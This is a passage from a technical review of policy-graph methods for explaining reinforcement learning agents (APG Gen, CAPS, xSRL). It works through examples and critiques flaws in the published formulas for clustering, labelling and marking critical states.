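**Predicting actions.** To forecast several steps ahead, the states within each node along the route must have the same onward probabilities. The probability that the agent will ever do something can still be correct with worse grouping. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate the probability that an agent will fulfil a goal by adding up the probabilities of all routes to it. Loops can make the number of routes infinite, so they work backwards from the goal and drop contributions below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. In the three-node graph, the routes from "make item 4" to "make item 1" have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. That total is correct because the agent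 always reaches "make item 1", but a quarter of it comes from routes the agent can't take, since only the two shortest exist.

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann) uses graphs with an arrow for every step the policy could take between groups of states. If no path in such a graph leads to an unsafe state, the real system is safe. A path that does lead to one may be spurious, meaning that no real path corresponds to it.

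A policy graph gives a similar one-sided guarantee, but only about the sample. If the graph has no loop, the recorded steps contain none, though the agent may still loop in states that the sample misses. A loop in the graph may not match a real one, so the builder has to trace it through real states. A set of nodes with no way out is stronger evidence of a real problem than a loop is, because no recorded step left the set.

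In the example, tracing the loop from 0000 leads to 0001, 0010 and 0011. The real path leaves the loop at 0010, which shares a node with 0000 but does not lead to "make item 3". In one of their repairs, Vinzent and colleagues compare the state where a real path departs with a state that follows the arrow, then add predicates for the variables that differ. They designed this repair for cases where the policy chooses a different action, but the comparison works here too. States 0010 and 0000 differ only in item 3, so the builder splits on item 3. Comparing 0010 with 0100 would also suggest an unnecessary split on item 2.

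*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes, where the aim is to show that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. Choosing the splits is much harder in these environments. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the same difficulty in checking a policy's actions over a whole region of states. The calculated bounds may be too coarse to settle the question, and splitting the region, the common remedy, can require an exponential number of checks.

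To check that a feature does not matter, the reader looks for nodes that contain states both with and without it. The "make item 3" node contains 0001 and 0101, so item 2 makes no difference to the action there. The reader can't infer anything about later actions from this unless the grouping is good. At ε = 1, for example, the "make item 4" node contains states with and without item 3, yet the agent's next action depends on item 3. The check also requires a sample that contains both kinds of state.

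### Which features matter in a given state

Topin and Veloso also use the record of splits to explain individual states. They claim that changing a recorded feature would make the agent treat the state differently, and that the agent ignores all other changes.

State 0001 is a counterexample. Its group, "make item 3", has no importance scores above zero and never splits, so the record is empty. According to the claim, no feature matters in this state. But two of these three changes alter the action:

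| Change to 0001 | New state | Action |
|---|---|---|
| add item 2 | 0101 | make item 3, as before |
| add item 3 | 0011 | make item 1 |
| remove item 4 | 0000 | make item 4 |

Because states are first sorted by action, items 3 and 4 don't appear in the record. A recorded state belongs to a node if and only if the policy takes the node's action there and the state matches the node on every recorded feature. Changing an unrecorded feature therefore keeps a state in its node as long as the action stays the same, a condition the claim leaves out.

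Topin and Veloso write in their introduction that the splitting starts from one group containing all states, but their pseudocode starts from one group per action. The claim fits the introduction better. If the four-item example starts as one group, item 3 has an importance of 1. After the split on item 3, item 4 has an importance of 0.5 in each half. With ε below 0.5, the result is the exact four-node graph, and every node lists items 3 and 4. With a higher ε, some nodes contain states with different actions.

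Their printed example, an eight-item task, has the same inconsistency. It describes one node as all the states with items 2 and 3, where the agent makes item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item 1, so every state in the "make item 1" group has them, and the pseudocode could never have split the group on them. The description must have come from something else, perhaps the features that are constant within the node.

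The previous section's repair, which adds those constant features to the record, works for 0001, where it gives "item 4 but not item 3". A more reliable repair is to change each feature of a state in turn, get the policy's action in the new state, and use the recorded splits to find the new state's node. The builder then lists a feature as relevant if changing it moves the state to a different node. For 15 features and 8,192 states, this takes about 123,000 policy queries, which require little compute.

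This test has limits too, because the policy's action in the changed state means little if that state can't occur. If APG Gen split on item 2 only because item 2 was correlated with item 3 in the sample, changing item 2 moves the state to another node even though item 2 doesn't affect the agent's action. Changing one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If an agent stops whenever either of two warning lights is on, and both are on, it still stops when one is switched off, so the test lists neither.

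## Clustering states at several levels of detail

Many tasks don't fit APG Gen's requirement of yes-or-no features and a deterministic policy. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a car in a valley must roll back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of the hill on its right. Each state consists of two continuous numbers, position and velocity. Someone could convert these into yes-or-no features such as "position above 0.3", but a badly placed cutoff would spoil every graph built on it. An agent may also choose its actions at random, with a 60% chance of accelerating right and a 40% chance of coasting, for example.

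McCalmone and colleagues designed CAPS to handle both cases. CAPS clusters the raw states into a tree, and the user sets the size of the graph by choosing the height at which to cut the tree. APG Gen controls the graph's size only indirectly, through ε.

### Recording the agent

CAPS starts by running the trained agent for fewer than 500 steps, over one or more runs of the task. McCalmon and colleagues' published code includes an example with three runs of Mountain Car. For each step, CAPS records the state, the action, the state's value, the policy entropy and the next state.

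Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. If the actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). With base-2 logarithms, an agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely actions give 1, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. CAPS later uses entropy to mark critical states. A deterministic policy has no action probabilities, so CAPS records the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead.

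Five hundred steps are easy to collect but cover little beyond the agent's usual routes. If the agent does something once in a thousand steps on average, a sample of 500 independent steps has a 61% chance of missing it. Successive steps in a run also resemble each other, so 500 steps from three runs contain less information than 500 independent steps.

### How CLTree finds groups

A decision tree learns from labeled examples, but recorded states have no labels. *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (Liu, Xia and Yu, 2000) solves this with a method called CLTree, which labels every recorded point as real and adds artificial points spread evenly over the same region. According to *FIND IT*, a paper on another clustering method, CLTree then picks the cut that best separates real points from artificial ones and repeats this in each resulting part. The finished tree usually has too many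 regions, so CLTree prunes it and merges regions. Regions with a high concentration of real points are the clusters, and the others are mostly empty.

For a two-dimensional sketch with made-up figures, imagine a square with position from 0 to 10 along the bottom and speed from 0 to 10 up the side. The agent's 100 recorded states lie in three patches:

- 30 states at positions 0–4 and speeds 0–3
- 30 states at positions 0–4 and speeds 7–10
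- 40 states at positions 7–10 and all speeds

CLTree adds 100 artificial points, one per unit of area. A cut at position 4 leaves 60 real and 40 artificial points on the left, and 40 real and 60 artificial points on the right. This lowers the entropy of the real–artificial mix by only 0.029, but that is more than the 0.011 from the best cut on speed. The next round cuts the left side at speed 3 and the right side at position 7.

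| Region after two rounds | Real points | Artificial points |
|---|---|---|
| position 0–4, speed 0–3 | 30 | 12 |
| position 0–4, speed 3–10 | 30 | 28 |
| position 4–7, all speeds | 0 | 30 |
| position 7–10, all speeds | 40 | 30 |

At height 1, the tree has two groups of states, left and right. At height 2 it has three, because the left group splits into slow and fast. The fourth region contains no recorded states, so it gets no node. A third round could trim the empty middle off the fast group, but the group would keep the same 30 states.

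*Interpretable Fair Clustering* (2025) criticizes this approach because generated data adds assumptions. One is the size of the region. If a single stray state had a position of 100, CLTree would spread its artificial points across a region ten times as wide, and its first cut would separate the crowded tenth from the rest.

CLTree also makes a more basic assumption, that groups are places where recorded states are dense. It splits where the states thin out, whereas APG Gen splits where the average value changes. An agent can switch actions in the middle of a dense patch, and CLTree would not split there if it used only position and speed. McCalmone and colleagues acknowledge that similar states don't always share an action or a value, so they add both to the data that CLTree clusters. In the four-item example, with each unfinished state recorded once, the real data is spread perfectly evenly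 over the three items that vary, so the first split has to be on the action or the value.

Newer methods could replace CLTree, because the rest of CAPS only needs a tree of groups. *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011) grows its tree from yes-or-no rules on the original variables, without artificial points. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) describes two other approaches. The simpler one clusters the data with any method and then trains a tree to reproduce the clusters. The other, ICOT, optimizes the clusters and the tree together.

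### Clustering what the network has learned

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, had already clustered the states of agents that play Atari games. These agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action from the screen. Zahavy and colleagues wrote features by hand, such as the ball's position and the number of missing bricks in Breakout, and used them to color and filter a map of the states. A person then identified clusters on the map by eye. For the Atari games, it is therefore only partly right to say that the method needs a lot of manual feature engineering, as McCalmone and colleagues object, or that it clusters hand-crafted features, as Liu and colleagues write in their 2023 extension of CAPS.

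Their automatic version clusters 120,000 game states using the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer for each state. It reduces these numbers to two coordinates with t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar points close together, and adds the value estimate as a third. It then forms the clusters with a modified version of K-means. Standard K-means assigns each point to the nearest of K centers, but the modified version compares a whole stretch of play with each center, so states close in time tend to end up in the same cluster. Zahavy and colleagues tried between 15 and 25 clusters and found that models outside that range were too cumbersome or too simple to analyze.

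Hand-made features shaped the clusters in one small test, a maze where the agent walks to a ball and back. The routes out and back overlap, so clusters based on maze coordinates mixed the two trips. Zahavy and colleagues fixed this by mirroring the coordinates of the return trip.

The practical advantage of CLTree over K-means is that its smaller clusters sit inside its larger ones. Going from 15 to 16 clusters in K-means can redraw every border, and the results also vary between runs. CLTree's borders are also easier to read because each is a cutoff on a single number, but this only helps if that number means something to the reader. Lunar Lander, the largest task in the 2022 tests of CAPS, has eight numbers per state, while a cutoff on one pixel of an Atari screen would rarely tell a reader anything. For agents that see images, a builder could run CLTree on the network's activations, but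 the borders would no longer be readable.

### Putting actions on the arrows

Once the user cuts the tree at some height, each group with recorded states becomes a node. CAPS draws the arrows by counting steps, as APG Gen does, but it gives each action its own arrow. Suppose a node has 50 recorded steps. In 30 of them the car accelerates right and reaches node B, in ten it coasts to B, and in ten it coasts to C. The arrows have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The two coasting arrows add up to 0.4, the probability that the agent coasts. When it coasts, the probability that it reaches C is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5.

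A node in a CAPS graph can have several outgoing arrows because the environment is random or because the agent takes different actions there. A single probability on each arrow would mix these two causes, but the actions shown on the arrows separate them. In the graph for the card game Blackjack, the agent always takes another card when its hand is worth 16 or less. Many arrows leave that node, all with the same action, because the next card is random. Mountain Car's environment has no randomness, but the agent alternates among all three of its actions at the bottom of the valley, so the arrows there show different actions.

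A node can have several actions even if the policy is deterministic. An agent that always accelerates left in half of the node's states and right in the other half produces the same arrows as an agent that chooses between left and right at random in every state. The builder can tell them apart by querying the policy in a few of the node's states.

Clustering on the action can also do the opposite and hide real randomness. If an agent chooses left or right at random at the bottom of the valley, CLTree may put the steps where it went left in one node and those where it went right in another. Each node then appears deterministic, and a reader who sees the car at the bottom can't tell which node applies. Clustering on the policy's action probabilities instead of the action taken would avoid this.

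Liu and colleagues also explain how to end a graph when the task has no goal. The builder picks a maximum run length, and runs that reach it lead to the end node. Arrows into that node therefore depend partly on the chosen limit.

### Choosing the height

CAPS can suggest a height to users who don't want to pick one. It calculates a total for each height and takes the height with the lowest:

total = value score + average action entropy + α × number of nodes

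The value score checks the arrows against the agent's value function. For each node c, V(c) is the average value of its states. CAPS then estimates the same quantity from the nodes that c leads to:

V_est(c) = γ × Σ P(c → c′) × V(c′)

Here P(c → c′) is the share of c's steps that lead to node c′, Σ sums over all nodes, and γ is the discount factor. The value score is the average of (V(c) − V_est(c))² over all nodes.

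The second term measures how concentrated each node's steps are on a single action. CAPS calculates the share of a node's steps that use each action, takes the entropy of those shares, and averages the entropy over all nodes. The last term adds a penalty of α for every node.

McCalmone and colleagues found that the first two terms fall as the graph grows, so only the price per node keeps the rule from always choosing the largest graph. Some made-up figures show how much depends on α:

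| | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 4 | 8 |
| Value score | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Average action entropy | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total at α = 0.1 | 3.0 | **1.9** |
| Total at α = 0.5 | **4.6** | 5.1 |
| Total at α = 0.1, all rewards divided by ten | **1.02** | 1.11 |

The choice switches from height 4 to height 3 when α passes 0.375. The last row shows the effect of dividing every reward by ten. This divides the values by ten and their squared errors by 100, so the value scores shrink to 0.02 and 0.008. The rule now picks the smaller graph, which is undesirable because neither the agent's behavior nor the groups have changed.

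The averages also count every node equally, however few steps it has. Suppose a node of 100 steps has an action entropy of about 1, and the next cut splits off three steps that all have the same action. The average for the two nodes is then about 0.5, although the action is as unclear as before in the other 97 steps. Weighting each node by its number of steps removes this effect.

### The missing reward

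A more serious problem is that the formula for V_est printed in both the 2022 and 2023 papers omits the reward for the next step. The value of a state is that reward plus the discounted value of the state after it. In a task where every step has a reward of -1, V(c) and V_est(c) therefore differ by 1 even if the grouping is perfect, and the value score is 1 when it should be 0.

This can make a bad graph look better than a perfect one. The scores below are for the four-item example, with each of the eight unfinished states recorded once.

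| Grouping | Nodes | Value score as printed | Value score with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| all states together | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| one group per action | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| exact graph | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

The exact graph scores 0.75 rather than 1 because the last step of a run carries no penalty in PrereqWorld. Under the printed formula, the exact graph has the worst value score of the three, and a single node containing every state has the best. The entropy term partly offsets this, since the single node mixes three actions and has an entropy of 1.5. The full rule ranks the exact graph above the single node when α is below about 0.3, or below about 0.55 if the reward is included.

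The error can also favor graphs that are too large. If one node always ends the run with a reward of 10, the missing reward adds 100 to that node's squared error. This adds 25 to the average error over the nodes in a graph with four nodes, but only 12.5 in a graph with eight. The larger graph therefore gets an advantage of 12.5 that is unrelated to its accuracy.

The value score is based on a measure by Zahavy and colleagues. Their measure includes the reward and divides the error by the size of the true values, so the units of reward cancel out.

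A builder who uses the CAPS rule should make the same two corrections to it. The first is to record the reward at each step, which CAPS's data doesn't include, and add the node's average reward to V_est. The second is to divide the value score by the variance of value across the sample, so that multiplying all rewards by a constant no longer affects the choice. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, also helps, because a given α then means about the same thing in a task with two actions as in one with ten. Choosing α still requires a judgment about how much detail a reader can use, so it is worth looking at the graphs one height above and below the suggested one.

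### Moving between two heights

Going down one level splits some nodes in two and leaves the states in the others unchanged. For example, McCalmone and colleagues show graphs of the same agent at heights 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers can learn more about the policy and the environment by comparing levels.

Splitting a node changes its arrows in a predictable way. Suppose a node has 40 recorded steps, of which 30 stay inside it and ten lead to the goal. Its arrow to itself has a probability of 0.75 and its arrow to the goal 0.25. One level down, it splits into nodes U and W with 20 steps each. Half of U's steps stay in U and half lead to W, while half of W's steps stay in W and half lead to the goal. In total, 30 steps still remain within U and W, and ten reach the goal. The finer graph also shows an order missing from the coarser one, because the agent reaches the goal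 only from W.

Arrows from other nodes into the old node are divided between U and W. A split can therefore serve as the previous section's check for nodes that mix different states. If both halves still branch in the same way, though, the split may have used the wrong number.

Smaller nodes are also more likely to miss rare outcomes. With 500 steps spread evenly across the nodes, going from eight nodes to 32 raises the chance that a given node misses an outcome that occurs 5% of the time from about 4% to about 45%.

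The level of detail also affects any average shown in a node. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) keeps the CAPS graph and adds two estimates to each node, future reward and the risk of breaking a safety constraint, both averaged over the node's grounded states. A risk of 10% could mean that every state is slightly dangerous, or that a tenth of them lead to certain failure. A cut lower in the tree may happen to separate the dangerous states from the safe ones.

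Cutting the whole tree at one height gives little control over where detail is added. In the two-dimensional sketch, going from height 1 to height 2 usefully splits the left group but only removes empty space on the right. In a larger tree, the same step could split a dozen nodes when the reader only wanted to look inside one. The tree allows cuts at different depths in different branches, although the CAPS rule compares only whole heights.

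### What "hierarchical" means here

The hierarchy in CAPS consists of groups of states nested inside larger groups. For example, "left and slow" is part of "left", which is part of the whole state space.

In reinforcement learning, "hierarchical" more often describes behavior. A hierarchical agent has skills that each take many steps, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats grouping states and grouping actions over time as different forms of abstraction, though a single system can use both. CAPS only groups states. Each of its arrows stands for one action at one time step, at every height of the tree, so a tall tree isn't evidence that the agent has subgoals. CLTree would build a tall tree even for an agent that moved at random, as long as it visited some places more than others.

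Zahavy and colleagues build graphs of skills, in which an arrow stands for everything the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching the next. They also calculate how long each skill takes on average. In Breakout, they found that the agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and then keeps the ball above them, where it scores quickly and safely. A CAPS graph could contain the same two phases as separate nodes or chains of nodes, but the reader would have to recognize them as phases. The skill graphs leave out transitions with a probability below 0.1, so they don't show the agent's rarer moves.

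## Putting the nodes into words and marking what matters

After clustering, a node is a list of recorded states and a few cutoffs on raw numbers, which means little to most readers. CAPS turns each node into a sentence using predicates that the user supplies. It does this with a modified version of the procedure in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017), which was designed for robots that work alongside people.

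### The earlier method

Hayes and Shah's system describes a robot's policy in words and answers questions about it, such as when the robot takes a certain action. It works with both hand-written control rules and learned policies. The system collects the states a question concerns and searches for the shortest logical expression that covers exactly those states.

It does this with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical expressions, which merges cases that differ in only one predicate. For example, a robot might stop when a person is near and it is carrying a part, and also when a person is near and it is not carrying one. The algorithm merges the two cases into "a person is near".

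According to McCalmone and colleagues, a predicate appears in the final label only if it holds in every state of the region, so a single odd state can remove it. If a predicate holds in 95% of the states an agent visits, it has a 60% chance of holding in all of 10 independent states and an 8% chance of holding in all of 50. McCalmone and colleagues found that the method often produced no label, especially with more data.

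The other problem is the amount of computation required. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a worst-case bound proportional to 3ⁿ ÷ ln n, where n is the number of yes-or-no variables. That is about 26,000 for ten variables and 1.2 billion for 20. In a team, each agent has its own copy of every predicate, so three agents with ten predicates each have 30 variables, which raises the bound to about 60 trillion. The 2022 method reduces the computation by removing predicates that are irrelevant to the question before it simplifies the rest. Liu and colleagues explain that CAPS leaves out the Quine–McCluskey step because the time and memory it needs grow exponentially.

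### How CAPS builds a label

The user must first sort the predicates into groups in which no two can be true at once, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly". CAPS then labels each node in three steps.

1. **Mark.** For every state in the node, it records a 1 for each predicate that holds and a 0 for each that doesn't.
2. **Count.** It keeps the predicates that hold in more than a share β of the node's states.
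3. **Join.** It connects two predicates from the same group with "or". For predicates from different groups, it calculates their correlation, which is 1 if they hold in exactly the same states and −1 if each holds exactly where the other doesn't. It uses "and" if the correlation is above a threshold δ and "or" if it isn't.

The work now grows only with the number of pairs, which is 45 for 10 predicates and 190 for 20. McCalmone and colleagues don't give the values they used for β and δ.

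They compare the two methods on Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. These are their example labels in shortened form:

| CAPS | Hayes and Shah |
|---|---|
| pole standing up; cart moving left or right; cart on the left or in the middle | no label |
| pole stabilizing to the right or standing up; cart moving right; cart in the middle | pole not falling left; cart moving right; cart in the middle |
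| pole stabilizing to the left or standing up; cart moving left; cart in the middle | cart moving left |

The CAPS labels contain more predicates because they tolerate exceptions. In the first node, the pole must not be standing up in some states, or the stricter method would have kept that predicate. In the third, the cart must sometimes be outside the middle. CAPS labels don't show which predicates have exceptions, though a builder could easily print the percentages. CAPS also doesn't negate predicates, so it can't produce "not falling left" unless the user supplies that as a predicate.

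The threshold β must be low enough to guarantee the reader at least some relevant description, as McCalmon and colleagues write that it does. If exactly one of five position predicates holds in each state, the most common one holds in at least a fifth of the states, so only a β below 0.2 guarantees that the label includes a position. But a low β also lets in more alternatives, and a label such as "moving left or right" rules out very little.

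### Ten states worked by hand

For a made-up example, suppose a node contains ten recorded states of a delivery robot:

| Number of states | Place | Speed | Carrying a box | Battery low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | corridor | fast | yes | no |
| 1 | corridor | slow | yes | no |
| 3 | loading bay | slow | yes | no |
| 1 | loading bay | slow | yes | yes |

At β = 0.3, CAPS drops "battery low", which holds in only 10% of the states. The other five predicates stay and form ten pairs. At δ = 0.5, CAPS joins them as follows:

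| Pair | Correlation | Joined with |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, loading bay | same group | or |
| fast, slow | same group | or |
| corridor, fast | 0.82 | and |
| loading bay, slow | 0.82 | and |
| corridor, slow | −0.82 | or |
| loading bay, fast | −0.82 | or |
| carrying a box, with each of the other four | undefined | no rule |

The published pseudocode adds these pairs to the label one after another and doesn't merge them into one sentence. The Cartpole labels follow a simpler pattern, with "or" inside each group and "and" between groups. An example of that pattern is "the robot is carrying a box, and is in the corridor or the loading bay, and is moving fast or slowly."

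That sentence is true of all ten states, but it would also be true if the robot drove fast in the loading bay, which it never did. McCalmone and colleagues write that their labels contain only combinations that occurred in the data, but this example shows that the pattern doesn't guarantee that. "Fast in the corridor or slow in the loading bay" would be more informative and would cover nine of the ten states.

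The correlations are undefined because the robot is carrying a box in every state. A predicate that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. In most programming languages the comparison with δ is then false, and CAPS falls back on "or". The result would be "carrying a box or in the corridor", which wrongly suggests that the robot might not be carrying a box. A builder can prevent this by always using "and" for predicates that hold in every state.

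Correlation is a poor test for "and". If two independent predicates each hold in 90% of states, both hold in 81% of them, but their correlation is 0, so CAPS uses "or". If two predicates hold in the same half of the states, their correlation is 1 and CAPS uses "and", although the label is wrong for the other half. A better rule would use "and" when the share of states in which both hold is above a threshold. This also works for predicates that never vary.

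*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes a method that keeps combinations together. It clusters the rows of 1s and 0s with K-means, and in each cluster it keeps the most common rows until they make up a set share of the total. The cluster's description lists the predicates that have the same value in all the kept rows, including those that are always 0. With two clusters and a share of 80%, the ten states give two descriptions: in the corridor and moving fast, and in the loading bay and moving slowly. In both, the robot is also carrying a box and its battery isn't low. Together the descriptions cover eight states and allow only combinations that occurred.

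Two nodes can also get the same label, because CLTree doesn't use the predicates. It might separate corridor states with a full battery from those with a half-full one, and both nodes would be labeled "carrying a box, in the corridor, moving fast". If their arrows are the same too, the builder can merge them without losing anything. If the arrows differ, the reader can't tell which node applies to a robot in the corridor, and the predicates are missing something that affects what the robot does next.

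### Critical states

In many states, the agent's choice of action hardly matters. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little with no effect on the trip, but it has to brake if a car in front stops suddenly. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the choice of action matters this much. They propose showing people what an agent does in the states the agent itself treats as critical, so that people can decide whether to use the agent and when to take over from it.

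One test for critical states is low policy entropy, which means the agent strongly prefers a few of its actions. Another is whether the value of the best action is far above the average over all actions. CAPS applies the entropy test to whole nodes by averaging the entropy over each node's states. It then outlines in red the 10% of nodes with the lowest average entropy.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that the entropy test fails for a deterministic policy, because its entropy is 0 everywhere and every state would count as critical. For these policies, CAPS uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values. A strong preference means low entropy but a large gap, so the builder has to mark the highest 10% of nodes. McCalmone and colleagues give the rule only for the lowest 10%, and applying that to the gaps would mark the nodes where the choice matters least.

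In the four-item manufacturing example, the node where the agent holds items 3 and 4 is critical. Its two states, 0011 and 0111, have gaps of 4 and 1, for an average of 2.5, while every other node has an average of 1. Huang and colleagues' measure, the best value minus the average value, gives 1.125 for this node and 0.75 for the others. This node still ranks highest, but by a smaller margin, because only one of the four actions in 0011 is seriously harmful and averaging over all four reduces its effect.

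A single threshold for the gap can't suit every task, because the size of the gaps depends on the units of reward. Marking a fixed share of nodes avoids this problem, but some nodes are then always red, even if the agent acts almost at random everywhere, and a graph in which half of the nodes are dangerous has no larger a share of red nodes than any other. Averaging can also hide a critical state. If nine states in a node have an entropy of 1 and the tenth has an entropy of 0, the node's average is still 0.9.

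Entropy also depends on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues note that training for reward alone can produce nearly deterministic policies, which make all states look critical. They trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents would act decisively only where doing so affected the reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because an agent can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as the clipping of extreme actions.

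Both tests measure what the agent has learned, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues see this as useful, because if a car treats braking at an empty crosswalk as critical, people can spot the mistake before anyone rides in it. But people don't catch every kind of mistake. In a study using the game Pong, the researchers showed 72 participants sets of critical states with different faults. Trust fell clearly when the agent took a wrong action in one of the states. It didn't fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set, which is harder to notice and may be just as dangerous.

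### Reading the Mountain Car graph

The predicates for Mountain Car form two groups of five. One gives the car's position, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", and the other gives its direction and whether it is moving slowly, quickly or not at all.

A reader of the graph starts at the node "at the bottom and moving right slowly" and follows the most likely arrows. There the agent mixes its three actions, and the car gains momentum. High on the left slope, the car reaches a red node where the agent coasts. From there the car runs down through the valley, climbs the right slope quickly and reaches the goal.

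The red outline shows that the agent strongly prefers to coast at that point, but not that coasting is better than accelerating. To tell whether it is, we would need to know what would have happened if the agent had accelerated.

### Steps and failures after a different action

In the 2023 version of CAPS, Liu and colleagues added a test of what happens when the agent acts differently at a critical node. They force it to take a different action once, then let it continue with its usual policy. They record how many steps it takes to finish and how likely it is to fail.

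The four-item example is small enough to work out exactly for the node where the agent holds items 3 and 4. The table gives the total number of actions to the end of the run, including the forced one.

| First action | From 0011 | From 0111 | Average for the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| make item 1 (the agent's choice) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| make item 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| make item 3 or item 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

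Making item 2 sets the agent back a lot only from 0011. In 0111 the agent already holds item 2, so the attempt wastes only one move. The node's average of 3.5 is wrong for both states. The chance of failure is 0 in every case because the agent always finishes eventually.

The figures on the published Mountain Car graph apply to an agent that keeps to its own policy. In the node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", the agent has an average of 47 steps left and a 0% chance of failing. These figures show that coasting works, but a reader who wants to know why the agent doesn't accelerate needs the same figures for acceleration. Liu and colleagues provide these through a separate tool that lets users ask "what if" questions.

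Forcing a single action is also a weak test in tasks with many small steps. One step of acceleration may barely change the car's speed before the agent goes back to coasting, so a small difference doesn't prove that coasting is unimportant there. A builder could instead force the new action for as long as the car stays in the node.

Liu and colleagues train a small neural network to predict from a state whether the agent will fail within a set number of steps. They estimate a node's chance of failure by averaging these predictions over its states. The training data contains about 100,000 samples, at least 200 times the number of steps CAPS needs to build the graph. If these samples come from the agent's normal runs, they may include few of the states that a forced action leads to, and the estimates would then be least reliable for the states the counterfactual depends on.

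The definition of failure also affects the figure. In tasks without a goal, Liu and colleagues count a run that exceeds a length limit as a failure. They acknowledge that the figure is hard to interpret in Blackjack, where every node has some chance of failure because the cards are random. A 40% chance of losing may be the best any player can do with a given hand, so judging whether the agent chose well requires comparing its action with the alternatives.

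### Reward and risk on the nodes

Shefin and colleagues get the reward and risk estimates in xSRL from two functions, called critics, that they train after the agent's policy is fixed. They can train these critics for any agent whose behavior they can record, without access to its internal workings. For any state and action, the task critic estimates the future reward, and the risk critic estimates the future penalties for breaking safety rules. Each node shows the average of each estimate over the node's states and the actions the agent would take in them.

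The training formula printed for the risk critic omits the cost, so a critic that gave every state a risk of zero would fit it perfectly. This is presumably a mistake, because the definition just before the formula includes the cost.

The critic discounts later costs, so the risk figure is not a plain probability, even when breaking a rule costs 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain crash ten steps away then has a risk of about 0.35, as does a 35% chance of a crash on the next step with no danger after it.

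The averaging adds a large error. Shefin and colleagues compared the figures on the nodes with the critics' estimates for individual states in Navigation 2, a task where the agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For an agent with no added safety policy, the normalized error was 44.5% for risk and 30.4% for reward. A supervisor can use the node figures to compare nodes whose values are far apart, but small differences mean little.

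Readers also can't use the node figures to answer "what if" questions, because the figures average over the agent's own actions. The critics accept any action, so a builder could use them to print the risk of each available action at a node without running the agent again. These estimates would be less reliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

xSRL also adds a reason to some arrows. Some agents have two policies, one for the task and one for safety, and the safety policy takes over when the risk of the planned action exceeds a threshold. xSRL tracks which policy chose the action in each state and marks the arrow "task decision" or "safety decision" according to the majority. The mark is the same whether the safety policy made 51% of the choices or all of them, so here too a percentage would be more informative.

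## Choosing the features, and what they leave out

A policy graph can describe an agent only with the state features and predicates that somebody supplied, which together form the graph's feature vocabulary. For Mountain Car, the vocabulary is ten predicates, such as "at the bottom" and "moving right slowly", and a person had to decide the speed at which "slowly" becomes "quickly". If two states differ in a way the vocabulary doesn't cover, the graph can't describe that difference, however many steps are recorded.

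### Where the vocabulary enters

APG Gen uses the features to group states. Every PrereqWorld state is already a row of 0s and 1s, so Topin and Veloso never tested converting other kinds of states into binary features. If the features leave something out, APG Gen can't split states on it at any value of ε. A node may then mix states with very different futures, which would make its arrows misleading.

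The claim that the agent is "oblivious" to the features APG Gen didn't use applies only to features on the list. The agent may still react strongly to a property that nobody turned into a feature.

In CAPS, including the 2023 version by Liu and colleagues, the predicates only label groups that already exist. McCalmon and colleagues therefore argue that the predicates can't affect the graph's fidelity, which is the share of steps on which the summary's action matches the agent's. This holds for a program that finds each state's node from the raw numbers. But a person who has only the labels must find the node through the predicates, and if two nodes share a label, that person can't tell them apart and so can't get the graph's full accuracy.

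A third kind of graph has no separate grouping step. Domènech i Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, make every combination of predicate values that occurs in the records a node of its own. They study Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks work together to deliver soups. Ten predicates describe each state from one cook's point of view:

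| Predicates | Number | Possible values of each |
|---|---|---|
| what the cook holds, what the partner holds | 2 | 5 |
| state of the pot | 1 | 4 |
| compass direction of the partner | 1 | 8 |
| next move on the fastest route to the onions, tomatoes, dishes, pot, serving counter or soup | 6 | 6 |

To build the graph, they run the trained agent 1,500 times in a kitchen, translate every state into predicates, and count the actions and transitions. As in CAPS, each arrow has an action and a probability. The "stochastic" version keeps every action that occurred at a node, and the "greedy" version keeps only the most common one.

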